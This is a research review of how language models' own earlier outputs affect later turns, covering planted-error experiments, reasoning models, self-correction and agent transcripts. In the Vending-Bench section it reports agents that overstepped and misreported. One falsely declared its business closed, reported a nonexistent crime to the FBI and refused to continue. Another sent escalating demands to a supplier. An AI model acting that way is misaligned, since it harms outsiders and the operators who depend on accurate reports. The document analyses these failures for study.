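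The experiment used 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done clearly worse in them than when it received the full instruction at once. On the pass/fail tasks, the model had solved the problem when the instruction came in one message and failed when it came in pieces. Replacing a single reply turned failure into success at least once in 76 of 157 such conversations, or 48.4%.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers replayed each conversation about six times and counted any one success as enough. If each replay had a 10% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the missing reply, the chance of at least one success in six would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true rate of lucky successes is unknown because Li and colleagues don't describe a control replaying the same conversations unchanged. They also started from failures on problems that the models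 were known to be able to solve, so a second attempt would often go better anyway.

Across all six tasks, replacing a reply improved the score 31.5% of the time, left it unchanged 57.6% of the time and lowered it 10.8% of the time. Failed pass/fail conversations already score zero and can't get worse, so all the drops must come from captions and summaries, which made up 80 of the 237 conversations. About a third of the replacements in those two tasks therefore lowered the score. Many of the model's earlier replies were helping, even though the conversations were selected because they had gone badly.

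Replacing earlier replies helped only slightly more than replacing later ones (the correlation between a reply's position and the effect of replacing it was −.139). This is weak support for the idea that models mainly suffer from committing to a first guess. The number of messages between the reply and the end of the conversation made almost no difference. Among the 151 conversations that improved at least once, two-thirds did so for more than one choice of which reply to replace. Several replies may have contributed to the failure, or these conversations may have been so close to succeeding that almost any change was enough.

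### Looking inside Qwen3-14B

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of influential replies inside Qwen3-14B, whose weights are public. A transformer passes a long list of numbers for each token from one layer to the next. The researchers replaced one of the model's replies and compared these numbers before and after the change at the user's later messages, which were identical in both versions. If an earlier reply changes how the model processes a later message, the numbers should change too.

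They changed slightly more when the replacement improved the answer than when it made no difference. This held when the researchers compared replies within the same conversation, using 193 pairs from 46 conversations, but reversed when they pooled all the data, because the groups contained different mixes of tasks. The comparison controlled for a reply's position but not its length, and a longer or more detailed reply might leave a larger trace whether or not it harms the answer.

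Next, the researchers tried to undo the benefit by putting the original numbers back in one layer at the last user message and letting the model continue. For table captions, there was some sign that this reversed the improvement. When they repeated the test on new captions, the pattern across layers was similar, but the effects in the layers they had chosen in advance were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

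Li and colleagues found no single signature that identified a harmful reply across all three tasks they examined. The model's attention to a reply, meaning how heavily it drew on that reply when processing later text, didn't predict whether replacing the reply would help. Blocking access to the reply from all later text had a clear effect on tool calls but not on Python or captions in the main test. Developers therefore don't yet have an internal signal for detecting when a model is relying on a bad earlier answer.

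### Why +.027 isn't the share caused by the model's replies

Splitting the request lowered the five models' average scores by between .137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and .224 (Qwen3-14B), or .186 overall. Dividing .027 by .186 gives about 15%, but this is not a valid estimate of the share of the loss caused by a model's own replies. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives −.149 / .211, or about −71%, and a share can't be negative.

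Neutralization removes everything the model said, so the +.027 gain is only the difference between the harm and the benefit of the earlier replies. It could come from two large effects or two small ones. For example, if wrong guesses lowered the score by .12 and correct partial work raised it by .09, removing both would give a gain of .03. The gain would be the same if the guesses lowered the score by .04 and the partial work raised it by .01. The 303 rescues and 195 spoiled successes suggest that both effects are substantial, though random variation inflates both numbers.

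The remaining gap is also hard to interpret. With every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", the models still scored about .16 below their results with the full instruction, even though none of their earlier statements were left to mislead them. Some of that gap may come from having to collect facts from several messages, some from losing useful work in the original replies, and some from how unusual it is for an assistant to say nothing but "Acknowledged".

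To measure only the harm, an experimenter would have to correct the wrong parts of each reply and keep the rest, as in a healed history. This is straightforward for a running sum, where every turn has a right answer. But after two of the five messages about John's tree, there is no right answer yet to substitute. The best reply at that point might be a question, which could have changed what the user said next.

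## Whether reasoning before answering removes the effect

Most of the models in the planted-error experiments answered without writing out any reasoning. A model that reasons first could check its earlier replies or work around them, but tests of this have given conflicting results.

Sinha and colleagues repeated their running-sum test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier totals was wrong, even when all of them were. With thinking switched off, Qwen3 models had become less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

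Laban and colleagues found that reasoning before answering did not prevent models from doing worse when a request arrived in pieces. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of the score it got with the full instruction and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, while the other 13 models averaged 61%. The two reasoning models also wrote replies about 33% longer than the others did. Laban and colleagues suspect that the extra assumptions in longer replies hurt the models' performance, but this is hard to confirm with only two reasoning models.

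Nam and colleagues found that planted errors also lowered the accuracy of a model that reasons before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on geometry problems after two wrong replies, even though they allowed it up to 2,048 tokens of thinking.

All four of these thinking models date from 2025.

### Why wrong totals didn't affect Qwen3

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue patterns in its context, and dropping the reasoning after each turn may let the model think about each new turn independently. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the model's earlier answers.

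Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because the same Qwen3 model can run with thinking on or off, and it was protected from the effect only when thinking was on.

Written reasoning by itself did not remove the effect either. Sinha and colleagues asked Gemma3 models, which are not thinking models, to work step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). When the history contained only the earlier answers, the models imitated those bare answers and stopped reasoning, so the researchers kept the earlier reasoning in the history. To plant errors, they generated faulty reasoning with a program, because changing only the final answers would have made them contradict the reasoning above them. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

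Comparing Gemma3 with Qwen3 can't show whether Qwen3 was protected by its training or by not seeing its earlier reasoning, because the models differed in both. Gemma3 lacked the training and could see faulty reasoning from earlier turns, while Qwen3 saw only the wrong answers. A better test would leave faulty reasoning in a thinking model's history. The result would matter for GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models, which keep their old reasoning and so may not have the same protection.

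It is also unclear from the paper whether Qwen3 used its earlier totals. If it ignored them, it had to add up all 100 numbers again, which would give the true total. But turn accuracy counts a return to the true total as a mistake, so a model that recalculated everything should have scored close to zero when every earlier total was wrong. Either Qwen3 used the last total in its history, or the researchers scored this test against the true total. In the first case, Qwen3 made no extra mistakes but still gave the user a wrong total.

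### Could the model work out the answer again?

The results might conflict because reasoning helps whenever a model can recompute a step from the original inputs, but not when it has to recognize that an assumption was its own. In the running sum, the words and the dictionary are always available, so the model can redo any step. If a model has assumed a bank fee, redoing the addition carefully would not reveal that the fee was an assumption.

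Split conversations fit this idea only partly. By the last message, the user has supplied every fact, so o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could have ignored their earlier answers and solved the whole problem again, but having the facts was evidently not enough to make them do so. This may be because a user who adds one more detail seems to be asking for a small change to the existing answer, whereas the running sum requires a new calculation on every turn.

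The results from Laban and colleagues can't show that the models' own replies caused the drop. The replays of real conversations are more direct evidence, because two thinking models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better without their own earlier replies. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) likewise attributes failures over several turns to models sticking to outdated reasoning. It proposes training on problems that a model solves when given the full instruction but fails when the information arrives over several turns.

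The geometry result is harder to reconcile because Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 27 points even though the user repeated the whole problem each time, so the model could have recomputed the answer. The limit on thinking may have been too low for these problems. Gemini may also have fallen back on the planted answer mainly when it couldn't solve the problem reliably, which would fit the finding that skill at a problem gave it some protection. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help distinguish these possibilities.

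For many requests there is no correct answer to recompute. Nam and colleagues gave models open-ended questions from real users, sampled 50 answers to each, and counted how many were different. They then planted one of the model's own answers five times in the history and sampled 50 more. On one set of 95 questions, the results were:

| Model | Different answers out of 50, nothing planted | After five planted replies |
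|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 7.9 |

One user asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days. Gemini originally worded every answer differently, but after seeing one answer five times, it gave an identical answer in 44 of 50 attempts. Gemini is the one model we know was reasoning before it answered, and it repeated itself the most, although repeating an acceptable answer isn't a mistake.

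So the proposed explanation needs to be narrower. Reasoning seems to protect a model when the task requires a new calculation that the model can do reliably.

### Thinking in models from 2026

*Hy-MultiTurn* provides results for newer models. Its 209 Chinese conversations run for 12 to 76 turns, and the researchers tested five models with thinking both on and off: Qwen 3.6 Plus, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, Hy3 and a preview version of Hy3. Thinking raised the overall score, a weighted share of the requirements that a response met, by between 7 and 14 points. The gains varied widely by type of conversation:

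| What the model has to do | Average gain from thinking, in points | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects that match several conditions | 20.5 | 17.6 to 23.5 |
| Remember a detail mentioned in passing | 18.1 | 13.1 to 21.0 |
| Follow many accumulated instructions | 13.1 | 3.2 to 22.0 |
| Work out what "it" refers to | 7.3 | 3.6 to 12.5 |
| Use the latest version of a value that has changed | 3.2 | −9.4 to 10.3 |
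| Hold back from acting until a condition is met | 0.9 | −1.4 to 2.6 |

The row about changing values matters most here. In these conversations, a user might set a price, raise it and then change it back, while the model's earlier replies still contain the old figures. Removing the model's replies reduced errors in this type of conversation. Thinking helped much less here than with finding objects or remembering details, and Kimi K2.5 did worse with thinking than without it.

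Each type has only about 35 conversations, so the differences for individual models are rough estimates. The conversation history also differed between the two conditions. In four of the six types, including the one with changing values, each model continued from its own replies, so thinking could affect the earlier replies as well as the final one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same difficulty with thinking set to high. It scored 53.8 on changing values, compared with 71.7 overall, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.4. After a price changed several times, Gemini gave one the user had already replaced. The researchers attribute this to outdated values in its earlier replies, but they inferred the cause from the conversation and didn't test it separately for Gemini.

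More reasoning helped least when the right response was to wait. In one conversation, a company's rules allow it to quarantine a batch of medicine only after certain formal triggers. None has occurred, but the user asks for a full quarantine plan. Models often wrote the plan, and more reasoning barely changed this. Removing their earlier replies also made little difference, so this failure probably has little to do with self-conditioning.

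### Mistakes inside one reasoning trace

A model's reasoning is also output that becomes part of its input, and it can be much longer than the final answer. If earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, one might expect errors to become more frequent as the reasoning gets longer.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values a model could look up and add in a single turn while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the models added the numbers one at a time, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 additions, and Gemini made about one per 540.

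On this task the method is given and each step is easy, but competition mathematics requires a model to choose an approach, and a poor early choice can lead to a wrong answer. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests this on QwQ-32B and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each model, the researchers took ten wrong solutions to problems that the model sometimes got right. They kept the first 15% of each solution and had the model continue it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started from scratch.

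The researchers call this the prefix dominance trap. The name is a little strong for a result from ten problems per model. The openings, taken from the first 15% of failed solutions, may also have been entirely correct but followed an unpromising approach. The experiment does show that these models often failed to abandon a poor start, although they had plenty of room left to do so.

The models did better when they could read short summaries of other attempts at the same problem. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the loss shrank from 19.9 points to 7.8. The summaries may have helped it recognize its own mistakes or given it a better approach to copy.

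*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a similar test with openings that covered 10% to 90% of a wrong solution. It reports that training on such openings makes models better at recovering from early mistakes.

The opening of a model's reasoning can also settle a decision that involves no calculation, such as whether to refuse a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined this decision in four small open reasoning models. Their reasoning mostly continued in the direction it started, and most individual sentences had no effect on the decision. Turning thinking on made some models refuse more and others comply more, but none became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

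### The self-correction gap

In 2023, before thinking models existed, Jie Huang and others reported that models generally couldn't improve their own reasoning without outside feedback. They tested models much older than today's, and their result left open whether those models couldn't recognize their mistakes or just didn't look for them.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without a correction when the 3 was in its own reply.

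Tsui measures the gap as

1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of its own, its recovery rate is 75% lower for its own mistakes. This gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without thinking, on tests ranging from trivial sums to multi-step math problems.

This doesn't necessarily mean that models trust their own statements more, because the two versions also differ in where the mistake appears. When it is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, but when it is in the model's own output, the model continues a reply that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who made the mistake from where it appears. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's mistake reduced the gap by 89.3%, so part of the problem may be that the model stops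 as soon as it has an answer.

Who appears to be speaking also seems to matter. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui compared the internal activity produced by the two versions and shifted it toward the pattern for a user's mistake. This led the models to correct more of their own mistakes. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, which suggests that it works differently.

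Reasoning models had only a small gap, and some corrected their own mistakes slightly more often than the user's. The Qwen3 results are especially useful because the same models ran with thinking on and off. The table gives the share of problems they solved despite a mistake in their own reply, averaged over three sets of tests:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking off, with "Wait" added | Thinking on |
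|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

These results also bear on why Qwen3 withstood wrong totals in the running sum. Here the mistake was in the reply the model was still writing, so removing old reasoning can't have protected it. Thinking must also help in some other way, at least with a single mistake in a short problem.

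Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In most of the ordinary training collections Tsui examined, a typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two large collections of model reasoning, a typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 of these reasoning examples reduced its gap by 76%. The model was trained only to imitate the examples, so a model may be able to learn to correct itself without reinforcement learning of its own.

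The gap is much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, which they could therefore have corrected in their own replies but didn't. They missed the rest even when the errors were attributed to the user, perhaps because they didn't know enough to recognize them.

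## Errors and escalating commitments in recorded agent runs

Several research groups have read large numbers of AI agent transcripts to find out why runs fail. The transcripts cover more realistic work than adding numbers or answering the same question five times. But researchers have rarely changed what an agent wrote earlier and run the agent again, so readers have to infer the cause of a mistake from what came before it in the transcript.

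### Sorting failures by type

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that another team had annotated. The runs came from three benchmarks: GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; and WebShop, a simulated online store. From the annotations, they estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled self-conditioning.

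"Similar" is a loose standard here. The researchers searched for annotations that mentioned an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run broke down. But an agent can repeat itself for other reasons. If it searches a store, gets irrelevant results and tries a nearly identical search, it may have no better idea, and it might do the same with a clean history. The sample annotation from GAIA mentions only a poor plan and similar actions that didn't work. One from ALFWorld fits the pattern better, because an early memory note left out what the agent had seen and done, and all the later notes left out the same details.

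To apply some of the labels, annotators also had to guess causes from a transcript. One label, for example, is for plans that are too long or illogical "because of prior errors". The collection held only failed runs, and successful runs may contain just as much repetition. Sinha and colleagues warn that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective, and they give this as a reason for using controlled experiments. The percentages are therefore a rough estimate of the share of failures to which self-conditioning could have contributed.

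For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They had a language model sort the failures into seven overlapping categories. One of these, "history error accumulation", covers early mistakes that stay in the agent's working state and distort what it does later.

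Wang and colleagues' examples of this category differ a lot. In a database task, an early table fails to exclude deleted records and every later analysis uses it, which is an inherited error. On a website, an agent keeps clicking on something after the click has failed, which is repetition. In a third case, an email agent refuses a request several times and then gives in to emotional pressure, though its earlier replies were correct and the pressure came from someone else. Because the category includes such different failures, counting them can't measure self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues also put more weight on planning errors and on agents forgetting earlier constraints than on this category.

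The sorting is moderately reliable. Two experts labeled the same 40 failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with one of the experts was 0.84, so it closely matched one person's reading of cases on which the experts often differed.

Success rates in Wang and colleagues' study fell sharply as tasks got longer, but that alone is weak evidence that earlier mistakes led to later ones. The researchers lengthened the web and robot tasks by combining several independent short ones, so success rates would fall even if an agent's mistakes had no effect on one another.

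### Cascades in data analysis

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long series of questions about the same data. It has 68 tasks with about 33 turns each. In one 36-turn analysis of Netflix's markets, the agent calculates scores on turn 12, the user later adds a penalty to them, and on turn 24 the user asks for a result based on the scores from before the penalty. An agent that got the scores wrong on turn 12 will probably get turn 24 wrong too.

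The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48% accuracy. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex classify the wrong answers and checked a sample by hand. Between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) were what they call long-horizon errors, which they divide into three kinds:

| Kind of error | What happened |
|---|---|
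| Cascade | The agent handled the current turn correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier turn |
| State management | The agent selected, updated or restored the wrong version of the analysis |
| Context memory | The agent failed to recall or use relevant earlier information |

Cascades, here meaning inherited errors, were the largest kind of error. This finding shows that wrong results persist and spread through an analysis, but not that they make an agent worse at the next step.

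Inherited errors could also account for much of the 47-point drop. The average question depends on about three earlier results. If each is independently right 90% of the time, even an agent that makes no further mistakes will answer only 73% of such questions correctly. The questions also get harder, since requests to undo a change or combine several versions can't come at the beginning. Turn accuracy would be a fairer measure of decline.

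Agents took fewer steps per question as a task went on, with an average drop of 4.3 from early to late in the task. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents came to rely on existing tables and variables and did less checking. This may help explain how early mistakes survive.

To test causation, the researchers also erased the agent's stored variables and tables partway through a task. They left the conversation intact, and the agent had to rebuild what it needed. Accuracy on the remaining turns rose slightly in tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had been doing well. We would expect this if the reset removed corrupted results in some tasks and good ones in others. But some of the pattern may be a statistical artifact. The researchers grouped tasks by their scores without a reset, and a task that scored low partly through bad luck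 will tend to score higher on any second run.

### Current models and longer chains

Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models write programs that build simulated chain-reaction machines with 4 to 13 stages. For example, a ball might roll down a ramp, topple some dominoes and tip a seesaw. A judge model scores each stage from 0 to 10 on how well it works and whether it sets off the next one.

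Average scores fell steadily as the number of stages grew. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the whole program in one reply, its score for 13 stages was about a fifth of its score for short machines. Claude Fable 5.1 declined similarly, even when working as an agent in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra working in Codex declined least.

These results don't show why longer machines are harder. A model that writes the program in a single reply has no earlier turns to mislead it, although the code it has already written is still its own output. GPT-6 Astra did better in Codex, even though it probably had much more of its own output in context there. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Peng and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra in Codex to assemble the reference animations for one of the two sets of multi-stage machines.

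### How a late delivery became a report to the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) contains the best-known record of an agent building on a misreading. In the benchmark, a language model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent orders stock by email and sends a second model to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

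Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most successful model. It ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, and the second model reported errors. The agent had also misread the rules, and assumed that it would fail after ten days without sales. The rest of the run went as follows:

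| Message | What the agent did | What it assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190–193 | Searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an "Executive Team" | A system failure was about to end the business | The order was late, and the agent could still pay its fees |
| 245 | Gave notice that the business was closing | Its notice would close the business | The business stayed open |
| 311 | Protested against a $2 charge | Nobody could charge a closed business | This was the normal daily fee |
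| 359 | Reported a financial cybercrime to the FBI | Someone was stealing from its account | This was still the normal daily fee |
| 391 | Refused to continue | The FBI now held all its assets | It still had $476 and all its tools |

The agent had enough money to pay the fee for another 238 days, but it wrote imitation crime-database entries and announced that the business could not exist under the laws of physics. Its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

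The closure is the clearest case of the agent treating its own words as fact. The simulated business had not closed, and the only source for the closure was the agent's own emails. The $2 charge was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent continued as if it had closed and explained the charge as a crime. Qwen3-8B made a similar error in the ledger experiment when it continued from its own wrong count, although the correct one was in its context.

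Some of the agent's mistakes did not follow from its earlier ones. It misread the ten-day rule independently of misreading the delivery date. The closure also doesn't explain the accusation of theft, because someone who had really closed an account and then saw a $2 charge would normally suspect a billing error.

This is what self-conditioning would look like, but a weak agent might make just as many mistakes without it. Another possible explanation, from the in-context inference account, is that each alarmed email made the transcript look more like the work of someone in a crisis, and the model continued it in that style. Replaying the run with message 245 corrected would help show whether the closure notice mattered.

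The simulation probably contributed too. Only suppliers with real email addresses replied, so the "Executive Team" never answered, and in one email the agent cited the lack of response as a reason to go further. When the agent stopped using its tools, the software always sent the same sentence telling it to continue its mission, and never told it that the business was still open.

### The same misreading in other runs

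Most of the derailed runs that Backlund and Petersson describe began when the agent assumed that an order had already arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation. The goods could still arrive later that day, so waiting would have solved the problem.

After that, the runs differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

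In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later stopped calling its tools correctly. It wrote that it was advancing to the next day but never called the tool to do so. This lasted for about 1,300 messages, some copied word for word from earlier ones. Of these failures, this one looks most like a model copying its own recent output, although the software also sent the same reminder every time, which could have contributed to the repetition.

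Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081, it reread a delivery email and noticed that the email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine filled and made some sales. The agent had the information it needed to correct itself long before it did.

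### Did the agents run out of memory?

Each agent in the main test saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes. Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when this context window filled up and found little connection. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day the agent stopped selling was 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25, 86 days before its window would have filled.

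They conclude that growing input alone can't explain the breakdowns. That seems right, but nine averages are not much data. Once the memory is full, the oldest text also starts to drop out, so lost information may still be why an agent fails 51 days later.

Dropping old text doesn't necessarily remove a false premise. The Sonnet agent repeated the supposed closing date in messages 311, 391 and 471, which kept the claim in recent text.

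In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse. Larger memories made the context longer and also put more of the agent's own output in it, so either change could explain the result.

### Vending machines in 2026

All the models in *Vending-Bench* are now old. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five much newer models on a harder job, running 20 vending machines with one shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Each model did three runs, and all 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000 yuan. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, less than the 211,000 earned by a simple program with fixed restocking rules.

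Shi and colleagues describe less dramatic failures than those in the older test. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although some of the products had no sales in that period. It had 2,158 unexpired units of one of these unsold products in the warehouse and ordered 80 more. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three units. It corrected the four requests after the software rejected them, then repeated the original requests five days later and corrected them the same way.

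These agents may have been copying their earlier orders, or they may have made the same wrong decision twice because they faced the same situation twice. Shi and colleagues say that the cases don't show how common such behavior is or what causes it. Daily growth in assets slowed in 13 of the 15 runs between the early and late periods, but they caution that conditions in the simulation also changed.

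Nothing like the FBI run appears here, and better models are only one possible reason. *AutoVend* gives the agent a report every morning with its true cash, stock and deliveries, and the instructions warn that orders may arrive early or late. That would prevent the misreading that led the older agents to fail, much as a daily reminder of the true count kept the ledger model accurate. The agents also had no email tool, so they couldn't have written to the FBI.

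### A false goal in Pokémon

Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a long run in which a false belief had a different origin. Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing an original Pokémon game, in which thirsty guards block the way until the player gives them a drink. In a later remake, the drink has to be tea. The model apparently confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which isn't in the original game.

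The mistake probably came from the model's training, but it seems to have persisted because of the agent's own records. The report's term for this is "context poisoning", which means that false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to undo. The agent can then become fixated on an impossible or irrelevant goal.

Google also observed that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. By then the context was both very long and full of the agent's own actions, so self-conditioning, long-context degradation, or both could have caused the repetition.

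### Is drastic action common?

Threats and accusations against outsiders appear to be rare in these records. Backlund and Petersson ran nine models five times each in their main test, and they describe two runs in which an agent behaved this way. In most of the other failures they describe, the agent gave up, waited, or turned to a side project such as finding a new location. The agents in the other studies mostly repeated useless actions or passed on wrong numbers, which is less alarming but could easily go unnoticed.

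These records don't give a reliable rate of drastic runs, because Backlund and Petersson didn't count them and presumably chose striking excerpts. The possible harm also depends on the agent's tools. An agent without email can't threaten a supplier, while one with access to a company's payments could do real damage with a single wrong step. The records do show that an agent can go from an ordinary misunderstanding to a serious accusation without anyone trying to mislead it.

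### Sticking with a failing choice

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. If language models do the same, that could help explain why an agent keeps to a bad plan. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this with a classic psychology experiment.

The model plays a financial executive who gives $10 million to one of two divisions of a company. Five years later, it sees how that division has done and splits another $20 million between the two. In half of the trials, a predecessor made the first decision instead. Each of the four conditions had 500 trials:

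| Who made the first choice | How the chosen division did | Average amount it received next |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Badly | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $5.18 million |
| The model | Well | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $14.19 million |

The model gave a failing division less than a quarter of the money when it had made the original choice itself, and slightly more when someone else had, so it didn't escalate its commitment. In the original experiment, people invested most when they were responsible for a choice that had gone badly.

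The model didn't escalate as an adviser either. When a vice president proposed putting more money into a failing division, it didn't support the plan in any of 500 trials. But if the paper's description is right, it also supported only 12.6% of proposals to move money away from a failing division, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the investment over three rounds of messages. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2% of cases when one copy made the decision and the other advised, and in 99.2% when the two were equals. This may mean that discussion between two models can lead them into a bad investment. However, at least one of the paper's figures must be wrong. It gives the same numbers, 0.462 and 0.992, as the average share of money for one of the divisions in these two groups, and 0.487 as the overall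 average. The groups were almost equal in size, so those averages would give about 0.73 overall.

In the last experiment, the prompt cast the model as a vice president who had championed a division for over 20 years, owned stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college tuition to pay. That division was doing badly and another was doing well. The model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in 97% of the 2,000 trials.

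This effect is large, but it isn't clearly a bias. The prompt gave the character personal reasons to support the division, so a model that plays the part well might also support it. There was no comparison group without the backstory. The answers were also strangely uniform. At least a quarter were 83.6%, and many others were 64.61%, so the 2,000 trials provide less evidence than 2,000 independent answers would.

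Only some of these trials test the effect of a model's own earlier output. In the last experiment, the prompt supplied the entire history of commitment. In the basic investment task, the model made the first choice itself and readily changed course. The vending agent also wrote its own role, first as the owner of a failing business and then as the victim of a crime. None of these studies tested whether a role that a model has written for itself affects it as strongly as one in the prompt.

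In 2025, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly how seeing an earlier answer affects a model. The model answered a question with two options, received advice that it was told came from another model, and then answered again. The researchers showed it its first answer in some trials and hid it in others. When the first answer was visible, models changed their answers less often and became more confident in the first one. The question and the advice were the same in both conditions, so the visible answer must have caused the difference.

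However, the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with what a probability calculation would recommend. A visible earlier answer therefore makes a model more likely to keep its position, an outside objection makes it more likely to change, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. In the investment task, a division's poor results gave o4-mini a clear reason to change course. The vending agent received no objection, only a $2 charge that it had to interpret itself.

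## Tests of remedies: editing the history, restarting and training

The vending agent never checked whether its business had really closed. An obvious remedy is to make a model check its own earlier statements. Sinha and colleagues tried this in the running-sum task. Before handling each new word, the model had to check its last total and, if necessary, redo the whole sum. This helped Gemma3 models that wrote out their working, but only in the early turns. The checks made every reply longer, so the models filled their context windows sooner and then failed more abruptly. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled gained almost nothing. Wrong totals in the history hadn't affected them much to begin with, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

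Sinha and colleagues tested voting by having Gemma3-12B answer each turn many times and taking the most common answer. Accuracy improved only slightly, and far less than with step-by-step reasoning, even though the model wrote as much text in total. All the answers come from the same context, so a faulty history can push them toward the same mistake.

### Settings and warnings

Lowering a model's temperature also reduces the randomness in its output. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely next token. Laban and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With the full instruction in one message, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8. When the request arrived in pieces, it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 49.8 to 30.5, even with the simulated user also at temperature 0.

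Models at temperature 0 still vary a little between runs, and one different token in an early reply can change everything after it. A low temperature also can't correct a wrong guess, and it makes the model more likely to guess the same way next time.

Warning the model that a request may be incomplete helped very little. Such a warning is unlikely to make the model wait or ask if it doesn't detect that information is missing. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt explaining that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2, with Python up nearly 7 points and tool calls down 6. Lin and colleagues' "defer-until-complete" prompt similarly raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on split math problems from 65.9% to 67.0%.

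### Restating the request and starting over

If models lose track of facts spread over several messages, repeating the facts should help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier pieces of the request each time a new one is added. In RECAP, the conversation runs as usual, and then a final message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, lists every piece, and asks it to try again. These are the average scores on four tasks:

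| Model | Full instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
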